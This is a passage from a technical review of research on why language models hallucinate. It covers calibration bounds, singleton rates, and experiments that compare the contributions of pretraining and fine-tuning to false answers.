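| Always answers "14 March" | 1 | 0.997 | none | 0.997 |

All three are useless as classifiers because none can tell a true date from a false one. The first is perfectly calibrated, so by the theorem it must err almost every time. The other two are so badly calibrated that the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them, but only one of them avoids errors, so bad calibration makes it possible to avoid hallucination without guaranteeing it.

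The inequality holds for any kind of error, so anything that makes classification hard will make a calibrated model err. One cause is a model of the wrong type. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it can't use the "She" or "He" at the start of a sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". Kalai and colleagues show that any such model errs at least half the time on that pair of prompts, however much text it trains on, though a model that uses more of the preceding words can avoid these errors. Another cause is computational difficulty, as when a model is prompted to decrypt a securely encrypted message. Neither a better model nor more computing power would help with a birthday that is missing from the training data.

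### Why pretraining makes δ small

The theorem has no force if $\delta$ is large, so the argument depends on showing that pretraining makes it small. Leaving prompts aside, imagine a dial $s$ that multiplies the model's probability for every text in $\mathcal{A}$, after which the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1 again. At $s = 1$ nothing changes. At any other setting, the cross-entropy loss becomes

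$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}_s) = \mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) - p(\mathcal{A})\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat{p}(\mathcal{A})\bigr).$$

The middle term appears because a share $p(\mathcal{A})$ of real texts has become $s$ times as probable, and the last comes from the scaling. Differentiating at $s = 1$ gives

$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}_s)}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A}),$$

and the size of this slope is exactly $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, turning the dial one way or the other lowers the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum.

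Suppose 60% of a model's output falls in $\mathcal{A}$, against 50% of real text. Then $\delta$ is 0.1, and setting the dial to 2/3 lowers the model's share to 50%. This reduces the loss by about 0.02 per text, using natural logarithms. If the model's share were 51%, correcting it would reduce the loss by only about 0.0002. Cross-entropy therefore penalizes a large $\delta$ much more than a small one.

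The argument assumes that training gets close to a local minimum and that the model is flexible enough to imitate a simple rescaling of its probabilities. Both assumptions are plausible for large networks. In the 2026 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues also appeal to a more general result that minimizing cross-entropy leads to calibration.

A fairly low loss does not guarantee a small $\delta$, however. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs the single word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves like an ordinary base model the other 1%. It hallucinates in less than 1% of its output. Yet its loss per document is at most log 100, or about 6.6 bits, higher than the base model's, which is small compared with the total loss for a long document. The model would be useless for writing, but it shows that a model can come close to the best achievable loss and almost never hallucinate.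 Pretraining doesn't produce such a model, because it keeps reducing the loss by those last few bits.

### Facts without a pattern

To get a numerical result from the theorem, Kalai and colleagues need a case in which the classifier must do badly, which they call the Arbitrary Facts model. Each prompt $c$ has a set of possible answers, and the right one is drawn uniformly at random, independently of every other prompt. The training distribution gives the right answer with probability $\alpha_c$ and "I don't know" otherwise. A learning algorithm receives $N$ examples from this distribution.

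Ruth Calloway is another invented botanist, and no training example states her birthday. The training data doesn't depend on that date, so we can imagine training the model first and drawing her birthday afterward. Kalai and colleagues call this the key trick of the proof. Her true birthday is then equally likely to be any day of the year, and so is a false date that the examiner picks at random, so a classifier fixed before the draw can do no better than chance at telling them apart.

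On questions that the training data leaves unanswered, then, the classifier is wrong about half the time. Doubling its error rate gives the probability that a fresh example from the training distribution will answer one of those questions. This is a missing mass, and a version of the Good–Turing estimate measures it. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of prompts that exactly one training example answers, ignoring abstentions. The singleton rate is

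$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{N},$$

and the theorem states that, with probability at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $K$ is again the smallest number of wrong responses that any prompt has.

There is a matching upper bound. Kalai and colleagues construct an algorithm that memorizes every answer in the training data. On any other question, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise guesses at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and with probability at least 99% its error rate satisfies

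$$\mathrm{err} \;\le\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{\mathrm{sr}}{\max_c|\mathcal{E}_c| + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates and a singleton rate of 0.2, the two bounds come to:

| Training examples ($N$) | $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ | Lower bound for any model | Upper bound for the memorizing algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 0.90 | none | 0.33 |
| $10^6$ | 0.12 | 0.08 − δ | 0.21 |
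| $10^8$ | 0.01 | 0.18 − δ | 0.20 |

With a million examples, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%, less $\delta$. With a hundred million, it guarantees at least about 18%, less $\delta$. The bound rises because the term in $\sqrt{N}$, which allows for bad luck in the sample, shrinks as $N$ grows, not because models make more mistakes when they have more data. Below about 330,000 examples, that term is large enough to cancel the rest of the bound.

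The upper bound shows that no proof could raise the lower bound on errors much above the singleton rate in this setting. It doesn't limit the errors of real models, which don't memorize all their training data.

Abstentions in the corpus lower the minimum error rate but don't reduce it to zero. As in Leo Gao's argument about imitation, a calibrated model abstains as often as the writers did, no matter how little it knows. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the conjecture that a corpus with no errors and many abstentions would resolve most hallucinations.

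### What the singleton rate counts

Edda Morrow's birthday appears in only one obituary, so it counts toward the singleton rate. The memorizing algorithm would still answer "9 October" correctly, because it stores every fact in its training data. The theorem guarantees errors about people like Ruth Calloway, whose birthdays are not in the corpus. Singletons like Morrow matter because their number indicates how many people the corpus has missed. A real model may well fail to reproduce a date that appeared only once in its training data, but that would be an additional error with a different cause.

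The informal version of the theorem also fails to distinguish a share of facts from a share of training examples. Kalai and colleagues write that if "20% of birthday facts" appear exactly once in the pretraining data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, and the 2026 version repeats the claim. But the theorem uses the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. In the ten documents about birthdays, the two people who appear once account for 40% of the people but 20% of the documents, so the singleton rate is 20%.

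The two shares can be much further apart. Suppose a corpus covers 1,000 people, 200 of them once and the other 800 a hundred times each. Then 20% of the birthday facts are singletons, as in the informal version. But the corpus contains 80,200 examples, so the singleton rate is 200/80,200, or about 0.25%, one-eightieth of the informal version's figure. The error rate also weights each question by how often it comes up. A model that doesn't know most people's birthdays could still have a low error rate if most questions are about famous people.

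Kalai and Vempala consider the objection that a corpus the size of the web would contain few facts only once. They reply that developers try to remove duplicates, and that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of the distinct items appears exactly once, however large the dataset. Even in such data, the number of these singletons divided by the number of documents can fall as the corpus grows, because the number of distinct items can grow more slowly than the number of documents. Suppose that the number of distinct facts grows with the square root of the number of documents, and that half of them always appear once. A million documents then contain 1,000 distinct facts and 500 singletons, for a rate of 0.05%. A hundred million documents contain 5,000 singletons, for a rate of 0.005%. Whether more data removes this source of error therefore depends on how quickly new facts appear.

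### Models that escape the bound

The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper is stronger than its claim. They warn against concluding from their result that hallucination is inevitable. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues write that it is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample to general inevitability is a system with a calculator and a question-and-answer database. It does sums, answers a fixed set of questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, and otherwise says "I don't know". In a talk on this work, Vempala added that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

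A model that only repeats its training text also avoids errors, as long as the text is true. Copying the corpus with the right frequencies even gives the lowest possible loss on the training texts. This is consistent with the argument about the dial, because that argument concerns the expected loss over the whole distribution $p$, including texts that aren't in the corpus. A model that only copies gives those texts a probability of zero, so its loss on them is infinite. Developers would notice this as soon as they tested the model on held-out text.

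Giving up calibration is not enough by itself. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, work within Kalai and Vempala's framework and define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it outputs a statement absent from its training data. They prove that the expected hallucination rate is at least

$$g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{|U|}\right),$$

where $g(U)$ is the innovation rate, $|U|$ is the number of unseen statements and $K$, in their notation, is the largest number of facts the world could contain. Since $K$ is tiny compared with $|U|$, a model that makes new statements 5% of the time should hallucinate almost 5% of the time, however well or badly calibrated it is. The only way to avoid hallucination entirely is never to say anything new.

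That conclusion depends on the assumption that training data offers no clue to which unseen statements are true. The assumption is reasonable for facts such as a person's birthday or what someone ate for lunch, but not for inequalities such as 17 < 124,398, which a model can produce correctly without having seen them.

A useful model can answer birthday questions without ever erring if it gives the date whenever the training data contains it and says "I don't know" otherwise. It can match the training distribution perfectly on questions that the data answers, but it always abstains on the rest, where the writers of the training data often gave a date. Its $\delta$ is the total probability of those dates, which is the missing mass and so roughly the singleton rate. If the singleton rate is 0.2, $\delta$ is about 0.2, just enough to cancel the lower bound. Pretraining would penalize this model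 for abstaining where better-informed writers had answered.

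## How far the proof describes real pretrained models

In a talk, Vempala called Kalai and colleagues' work "entirely theoretical". The proof assumes error-free training data, but real corpora contain mistakes that a base model can copy, so in this respect real models should have a higher error rate than the bound. To get an error rate close to the singleton rate, the proof also assumes that facts follow no pattern, that each question has one right answer, that users ask the questions the corpus answers, and that $\delta$ is small. None of these assumptions holds exactly, and some of the ways they fail make errors rarer.

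### Facts with a partial pattern

A model can't infer Ruth Calloway's birthday from anything else about her, but it can infer from a Norwegian surname that a person was likely born in Norway, even if that person isn't in its corpus. Patterns like this lower the error rate.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave almost no room for a statement that is both new and true, which would make scientific discovery impossible. They add a middle group of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but does not settle. Let $\rho$ be the share of a model's new statements that fall outside this group, and $\gamma$ the expected share of those inside it that are true. Ignoring the few statements outside the group that happen to be true, the share of the model's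 new statements that are true is $\gamma(1-\rho)$.

Suppose 20% of a model's output is new, with $\rho = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. New truths make up 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8% of the output, and falsehoods make up 12%. Under the original assumptions, nearly all of that 20% would be false.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the idea by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences with given effects on gene regulation. They varied the singleton rate of the training data and counted exact matches with results newer than the models' knowledge. Higher singleton rates consistently produced more correct discoveries. The singleton rate therefore indicates how often a calibrated model should write something new, and how much of that is false depends on the subject. Nearly all new claims about birthdays will be false, so the objection limits where the theorem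 applies but has little effect on its main example.

Das and Srivastava tested whether new statements stay mostly false when the data has some pattern. They trained very simple models, which predict each word from the previous one to six words, on 2,350 customer reviews. Human labelers and four language models judged whether the output could be a review. The share of failures closely tracked the share of sentences that weren't in the training data. This is weak support for the theorem, because models this crude write garbled sentences whether or not facts are missing.

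### Validity and breadth

A separate line of theory studies the opposite case, in which valid statements follow a rule and the model has only true examples to learn from. As Das and Srivastava explain, earlier work had shown that no method can always identify an unknown language from such examples, but Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) that a generator can eventually produce only new, valid strings of that language.

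For example, suppose the valid strings are the multiples of some unknown whole number, and the examples so far are 12, 24 and 60. The number could be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. A generator can avoid errors by writing only strings that are valid in all six cases, such as 36. But if the number is 2, it leaves out 14 and most other valid strings.

In this toy case, more examples would soon reveal the number. For many richer collections of languages, no number of examples is enough to identify the language, and a cautious model will always miss some valid output. According to Kalai and colleagues, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's paper and a 2025 paper by Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas together show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

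The calibration bound gives a minimum error rate for a model trained on a finite corpus. The bound depends on how often the model produces each kind of statement, and the minimum shrinks as the corpus covers more of what people write about. The trade-off instead concerns which statements a model can produce at all. It gives no error rate and persists even with unlimited examples. It applies however developers trained the model, so it doesn't favor either side in the dispute over training stages.

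### Questions with several right answers

Real questions depart from the Arbitrary Facts model's single right answer in several ways, with different effects.

Some have many right answers. If someone asks for a town in Norway and 40 of the 400 names that sound plausible are real towns, a model that guesses blindly is right 10% of the time. The general lower bound also falls, by 40/360, or about 0.11. Other questions have few wrong answers. A true-or-false question has only one, which makes the bound useless, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain:

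$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of choices, and $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest Is-It-Valid error rate that any model of the given type can reach. If models of that type can do no better than chance, $\mathrm{opt}$ is 1/2, and the minimum error rate is 50% for true-or-false questions and 75% for questions with four options. These are the error rates of random guessing, and they do not depend on calibration.

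Longer answers, by contrast, are more likely to contain an error. A biography of Edda Morrow might contain ten claims, and Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a response as an error if it contains even one falsehood. If each claim is false 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 40% of such biographies contain an error. Kalai and colleagues also expect more hallucinations when there are several ways to write the same fact, although the bound itself hardly changes, because the number of wrong answers grows along with the number of right ones.

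### Questions unlike the training text

The theorem assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and expect higher error rates when the assumption fails. That seems right for unusual wording, but a change in how often people ask about each subject could raise or lower the error rate. A model that errs on 20% of questions drawn from its training distribution might err on 5% for users who mostly ask about celebrities, and on 80% in a benchmark of obscure questions.

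A model that has the facts it needs can still get a question wrong if the wording is unusual. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physicist who made major contributions but "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". Asked to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, a model may still pick Einstein, because text about special relativity is usually about him. The researchers wrote 2,925 questions in which a final detail ruled out one of two similar scientists. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models got between 2.5% and 37% of the answers wrong when they had to reply with just a name. Many of the errors involved facts that the model stated correctly when asked about them separately. A pattern in the corpus can therefore raise the error rate as well as lower it.

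### Miscalibration that reduces errors

A large $\delta$ prevents errors only if the model moves probability from false statements to true ones or to abstentions. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tried to cause this shift. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for publication.

Miao and Kearns started with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. Each of the 10,000 training lines listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the researchers raised the singleton rate from 0 to 100% by changing how often lines repeated, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This is compatible with the theorem, since the models also became less well calibrated as the singleton rate rose. But a bigram model predicts the year from the genre alone, so at least some of these errors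 come from the model's simplicity rather than from rare facts.

They then fine-tuned two versions each of T5 and GPT-2 on invented biographies. These models are older, but they are Transformers, the same type of network as current language models. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models hallucinated less and learned faster when it was low. The size of the effect varied so much with the model and the data that the researchers did not try to fit an exact formula. These results support the direction of the theorem's prediction better than the specific numbers it predicts.

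The researchers intervened by repeating a few training examples. In the bigram models, counting 312 of 5,000 examples twice halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Counting every example twice had no effect, because it left the proportions unchanged. With the smallest T5 model and a singleton rate of 27.65%, they trained normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%.

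The GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, responded differently. Repeating examples late in training made them hallucinate more, while repeating them early reduced hallucination by 8–10%. Repeating examples both early and late had little or no effect on any of the models. The theorem doesn't predict that timing should matter, so calibration can't be the whole explanation.

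The study also measured hallucination in biographies that the models wrote without a prompt, so they were free to choose whom to write about. Miao and Kearns explain the improvement by saying that repetition makes a model favor facts it has learned with high confidence, which means that the improvement comes partly from a change in what the model writes about. When a user asks about Ruth Calloway, the user has already chosen the subject, so the method may not help. When the researchers prompted the T5 model for particular facts, its accuracy stayed about where it was before the intervention, whereas without the intervention it would have continued to improve slowly. They also warn that a model could start bringing up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

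### False answers before any fine-tuning

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, come closer to isolating pretraining. They trained small language models from scratch on invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and home city. The main model had about 44 million parameters, was trained on no other text and had not been through SFT.

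The model first learned how common each value was, such as the share of people born in Shanghai. Its performance then stayed flat before it began to learn facts about individuals. The researchers also tested it on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. While it had learned only the overall frequencies, it assigned probabilities to the possible answers in the right proportions. Shortly after it started to learn about individuals, it began to give confident wrong answers about these new people.

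False answers about unseen people can therefore arise during pretraining alone, which counts strongly against any account that blames SFT for all hallucination. But this result doesn't quite confirm the theorem. The training biographies covered a fixed population, with repeated texts about each person, so few facts would have been singletons. The unseen people were outside the training distribution, and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them. The model was also badly calibrated on these people, whereas Kalai and colleagues derive hallucination from good calibration.

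This kind of overconfidence doesn't change how often the model is wrong. A blind guess among 100 equally common employers is right 1% of the time whether the model spreads its probability evenly or puts half of it on one arbitrary employer, but in the second case the model makes many of its errors confidently.

The model was still less confident about unseen people than about those in its training data. It could not have abstained, because no biography in its corpus included a statement like "I don't know", but post-training could teach a model to use this difference in confidence to decide when to abstain.

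Zucchet and colleagues next fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, and it had learned very little about the new ones. The damage was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns, which control how the network gathers information from earlier words, changed little. The researchers trace the damage to the feed-forward layers, where the network stores its associations between names and facts, and they reproduced the behavior in a tiny network with no attention at all.

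Further training on people the model had already seen did no such harm. In one test, accuracy rose from around 50% to nearly 70% on 120,000 people the model had rarely seen. So the damage comes from the new facts, not from further training itself. This fine-tuning used more biographies of the same kind, without questions or answers from a demonstrator, so it tests the effect of adding facts rather than imitation. The model is also very small, and its data covers only six kinds of fact.

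### Facts stored but not recalled

In the singleton argument, errors come from facts that are missing from the corpus. A model can also fail to produce a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

The researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and asking it to continue the text or answer a question. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without that text, two in the direction of the original sentence and two in reverse. If Wikipedia says that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, a direct question is where Oasis played its first show, and a reverse question is which band played its first show there.

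The frontier models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% even when they could reason first. With reasoning allowed, recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, and a larger share in stronger models. Smaller models had stored fewer facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

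These figures partly depend on a stricter test for recall than for storage. A fact counted as stored if the model usually got either of two tasks right, but as recalled only if it usually got all four questions right. A model that reliably answered three of the four would still count as failing to recall the fact. GPT-5 did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones (74% versus 82.9%), so some of its recall failures concern facts it could give when asked the more natural, direct question.

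Other results are harder to attribute to scoring. When models designed for reasoning reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall immediately, compared with at most 20% of those they had not stored. The models also struggled to answer reverse questions unaided, but had no particular trouble picking the right answer from a list. Kalai and colleagues' inequality allows for this gap because it sets only a minimum for errors in writing answers, so a model can be better at recognizing a right answer than at producing one.

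Missing facts explain only a small part of the error on facts like these. Models are known to do worse on rare facts, and this can happen because the facts are missing or because the model has trouble recalling facts it has stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. The difference in recall was larger: without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the first group and 84.6% from the second. A high error rate on rare facts is therefore not enough to show that the corpus lacked them or that the model never learned them.

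None of this contradicts the theorem, which sets only a minimum. The benchmark was also unlikely to find many missing facts, because it took all its facts from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in pretraining. The 70% figure therefore applies only to facts that an encyclopedia records. A test on little-known people, using facts that Wikipedia doesn't record, such as Ruth Calloway's birthday, might reverse the proportions.

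Calderon and colleagues suggest that better post-training could make stored facts easier to recall. But post-training may also have made some of those facts harder to recall. The main comparisons use models that had already been post-trained, so they can't show whether a fact was hard to recall in the base model or became so later.

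## What it means to call one stage the main source

The "main source" of hallucination can mean at least three things: the stage where false answers first appear, the stage whose removal would prevent most of them, or the stage where developers can most easily prevent them. Researchers could therefore disagree about the main source even if they knew exactly when each fact became hard for a model to recall.

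Both accounts can be right if they mean different things by "main source". Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of hallucination to pretraining, but they don't expect developers to fix it there. In the 2026 version of the work, they describe later training as an attempt to correct errors from pretraining. Kalai and Vempala had already concluded that good predictors may need post-training to stop them inventing one-off facts. Schulman complains that SFT, which could teach a model to admit ignorance, teaches it to answer instead. That can be true even if the base model was already inventing birthdays.

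Schulman didn't attribute all hallucination to SFT. According to The Decoder, one of the two broad types he described in his lecture was "pattern completion behavior", in which a model fails to express its uncertainty. A base model, which has had no SFT, can do this too.

### Wrong guesses and misstated facts

A model can answer wrongly because it doesn't know the fact, or it can know the fact and still get it wrong. On a test where every response is right, wrong or an abstention, the total is

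$$\text{errors} = U \times a \times w + K \times m.$$

Here $U$ is the number of questions whose answers the model hasn't learned, $a$ is the share of those questions it answers anyway, and $w$ is the share of those answers that are wrong. $K$ is the number of questions whose answers it has learned, and $m$ is the share of those questions it answers incorrectly.

Three hypothetical models each take a test of 1,000 questions. Each has learned 600 of the answers, and 5% of its guesses on the other 400 are right. Model A answers everything and gets 2% of the learned answers wrong. Model B is the same except that fine-tuning has damaged its memory, so it gets 15% of the learned answers wrong. Model C is like A but answers only 30% of the other 400 questions.

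| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown questions answered | 400 | 400 | 120 |
| Wrong guesses | 380 | 380 | 114 |
| Known facts misstated | 12 | 90 | 12 |
| Total errors | 392 | 470 | 126 |
| Correct answers | 608 | 530 | 594 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 0 | 280 |

These numbers are illustrative, but researchers have measured both kinds of error in real models. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) had three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer each question six times. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none was, and excluded the rest. When the researchers changed the prompt, the models misstated 4% to 24% of the facts they knew. The lowest figure came from a prompt that asked for factual answers, and the highest from one that opened with three wrong answers to other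 questions.

Adding an instruction to be factual and precise corrected 9–51% of the errors on facts the models knew, but only about 1–3% of the errors on facts they didn't know.

Whether a fact counts as known or unknown to a model depends on the test, as Calderon and colleagues showed with facts that models had stored but couldn't recall. Suppose that 100 of Model A's 400 unknown questions are about such facts. A quarter of its wrong guesses would then not come from gaps in the corpus, even though its answers would be the same.

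Both stages affect each half of the formula. Pretraining probably has the most influence on how many facts a model stores, but later training can make those facts easier or harder to recall. Post-training can greatly change how often the model answers when it lacks the fact, though the base model already has some tendency to do so. Misstatements can come from SFT, as in Model B, or from patterns in the pretraining text, as in the errors about Einstein that Hu and colleagues found.

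### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

We have to specify what would replace a training stage before we can ask what would happen without it. A model that had skipped pretraining would write gibberish, with no plausible false statements and no true ones. It is correct to blame pretraining for every error on those grounds, but this doesn't help identify the main source of hallucination.

Epidemiologists measure a risk factor's contribution against a stated alternative. A study of smoking in Canada, *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, defines that contribution as the proportional fall in disease if exposure dropped to the alternative level. For tobacco, the alternative is often no smoking at all.

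If Model A had learned all 1,000 answers but still misstated 2% of them, it would make 20 errors instead of 392, so missing knowledge accounts for 372 errors, or 95%. If it instead abstained as often as Model C, it would make 126 errors, so answering more often than Model C accounts for 266, or 68%. These add up to 638 errors, or 163% of the number it actually makes.

The total is too high because a wrong guess happens only when the model lacks a fact and answers anyway. It counts 266 errors twice, since either change alone would prevent them. Making both changes would prevent 372 errors.

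This problem is familiar in medicine, where the shares of a disease attributed to several exposures may total more than 100% (*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*). In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) use the example of lung cancer in workers who smoke and have been around asbestos. The risk was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. If these differences are causal, removing smoking would prevent 85% of the cancers among workers with both exposures, and removing asbestos would prevent 79%.

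Luo and colleagues propose a rule that makes the shares add up. The exposures split responsibility for a cancer equally if both played a part, and if only one did, it gets all of it. This assigns about 52% of the responsibility to smoking and 46% to asbestos, and leaves about 3% to other causes. The same rule assigns 61% of Model A's errors to missing knowledge and 34% to its tendency to answer, with 5% left over.

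But equal division is a convention, and other conventions give very different results. Online advertisers often credit a sale entirely to the last ad the customer clicked. If we treat post-training as the last click, we assign it all 266 shared errors, and its share rises from 34% to 68%.

Dividing the errors between pretraining and fine-tuning requires error counts with and without the missing knowledge, each measured with and without the extra abstention. The experiments described so far mostly change one thing at a time. Miao and Kearns varied how often facts repeated, while *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* varied the targets for unfamiliar examples. Each design can show that a factor matters, but not how many of the errors are due to each.

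This arithmetic doesn't show when the errors first appeared. Suppose Model A's base model abstained on 40 of the 400 unknown questions and guessed on the other 360, getting 342 wrong. If SFT didn't change those guesses and only added 40 more, at least 87% of Model A's errors would predate SFT. Pretraining would then be their main source in the sense of origin, but developers could still prevent 68% of Model A's errors by changing post-training alone.

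### Where prevention is easiest

The easiest stage to fix is not necessarily the one where most errors began. Giving Model A the missing knowledge would prevent more errors than making it abstain as Model C does, but someone would have to find 400 facts, some of which may not be written down anywhere. Abstention requires no new facts, but it loses a few correct answers, because Model C abstains on 14 of the 20 questions that Model A answers correctly by luck.

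Kalai and colleagues give a real comparison that looks much like Models A and C. On the SimpleQA test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini abstained 1% of the time, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained 52% of the time:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

If the two models knew the same facts, only about 4% of o4-mini's extra answers were right. They surely didn't know exactly the same facts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of abstention. But it shows that one model can make about a third as many errors as another with almost no loss of accuracy.

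Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model with no ability in Māori can simply decline a question in the language, whereas one with limited ability has to judge whether it can answer correctly. That judgment isn't always easy, but they argue that it takes much less computation than answering every question correctly.

### What each account predicts

An observation can favor one account over the other only where their predictions differ. The table uses the simple version of the behavior-cloning account, in which SFT creates the habit of answering without knowledge.

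| Test | Pretraining account | Behavior-cloning account | Do the predictions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts compared with common ones | More errors on rare facts | More errors on rare facts, because the model knows fewer of them | No |
| Base models with no SFT | Frequent wrong guesses about missing facts | Few wrong guesses | Yes |
| SFT with all unfamiliar examples removed | Wrong guesses continue | Wrong guesses become much rarer | Yes |
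| Unfamiliar examples relabeled "I don't know" | Fewer wrong guesses | Fewer wrong guesses | No |

Models rarely get national capitals wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite this in support of their theory, because almost every capital appears many times in the training data. But Schulman would expect the same result, because a model that has learned the capitals can give them without inventing anything. An experiment to separate the two accounts would have to change how often facts appear in pretraining while keeping the fine-tuning targets fixed, or change the targets while keeping the frequencies fixed.

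Base models offer a better test of some versions of the imitation argument. A base model's wrong guesses would count against Schulman's claim about fine-tuning, but not against Gao's argument in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, which treats prompting a base model as imitation too.

The prompt can also easily spoil the test. Researchers usually get a base model to answer questions by putting a few sample questions and answers in the prompt. If every sample gives an answer, the model sees only examples of someone who always knows. A fairer prompt would include some samples answered "I don't know".

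Removing unfamiliar examples from SFT tests the behavior-cloning account more directly. If the model then guessed just as often, those examples couldn't have taught it to guess. If it almost stopped guessing, the pretraining account would not easily explain the drop, since the model would still lack the same facts. A partial drop seems more likely and would leave room for both causes. The experiment has to count guesses on questions whose answers the model never knew. Kaplan and colleagues trained models without unfamiliar examples but tested them on facts the models already knew, so their result concerns factual forgetting.

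*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* makes a more exact prediction about relabeling. When a model can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar example, it can still lower its loss by learning which responses are common among such examples. The paper calls the best response of this kind an intelligent "blind guess":

$$P_{\mathrm{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,\,s_i)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i).$$

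Here $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the target for question $x_i$, and $P$ is a single response distribution that the model must use for every example in the set. In SFT, the best $P$ is the mix of targets in that set. If 70% of them are "I don't know", the model should abstain on about 70% of the questions it finds unfamiliar, as Model C does. If the same number of "I don't know" targets were spread at random over familiar and unfamiliar examples, the model should not learn when to abstain.

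If relabeling worked, it would not refute Kalai and colleagues. Their lower bound depends on generative calibration, which a model loses when it abstains far more often than the people who wrote its corpus. In the 2026 version of their paper, they add that aligned models should be poorly calibrated.

Model B's extra errors need separate tests because they concern facts the model used to get right. Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations. If SFT on unfamiliar examples strengthens a habit of answering whether or not the model knows the answer, new facts should do similar damage whatever the names in them look like. If the model is running out of capacity, the damage should spread across everything it knows and grow with the number of new facts. If new facts interfere with old ones that the network represents similarly, learning about an invented city should mostly damage what the model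 knows about real cities. In this last case, SFT would be the source of Model B's 78 extra errors, but through interference rather than imitation.

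## Fine-tuning and questions the model cannot answer

If SFT teaches a model what to do when it lacks an answer, then changing only the target answers in the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples should change how it responds to other questions it can't answer. Katie Kang and colleagues tested this prediction on the base model Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*.

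### Answers that copy the unfamiliar targets

Kang and colleagues first scored how unfamiliar each question was to the base model. On TriviaQA, a collection of short trivia questions, they showed the model a few sample questions with answers, then drew 12 answers to each question. If more than six were wrong, the question counted as unfamiliar. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, the score was the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right letter. The cutoff was 0.36, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.70, so a question could count as unfamiliar even if the model favored the right option.

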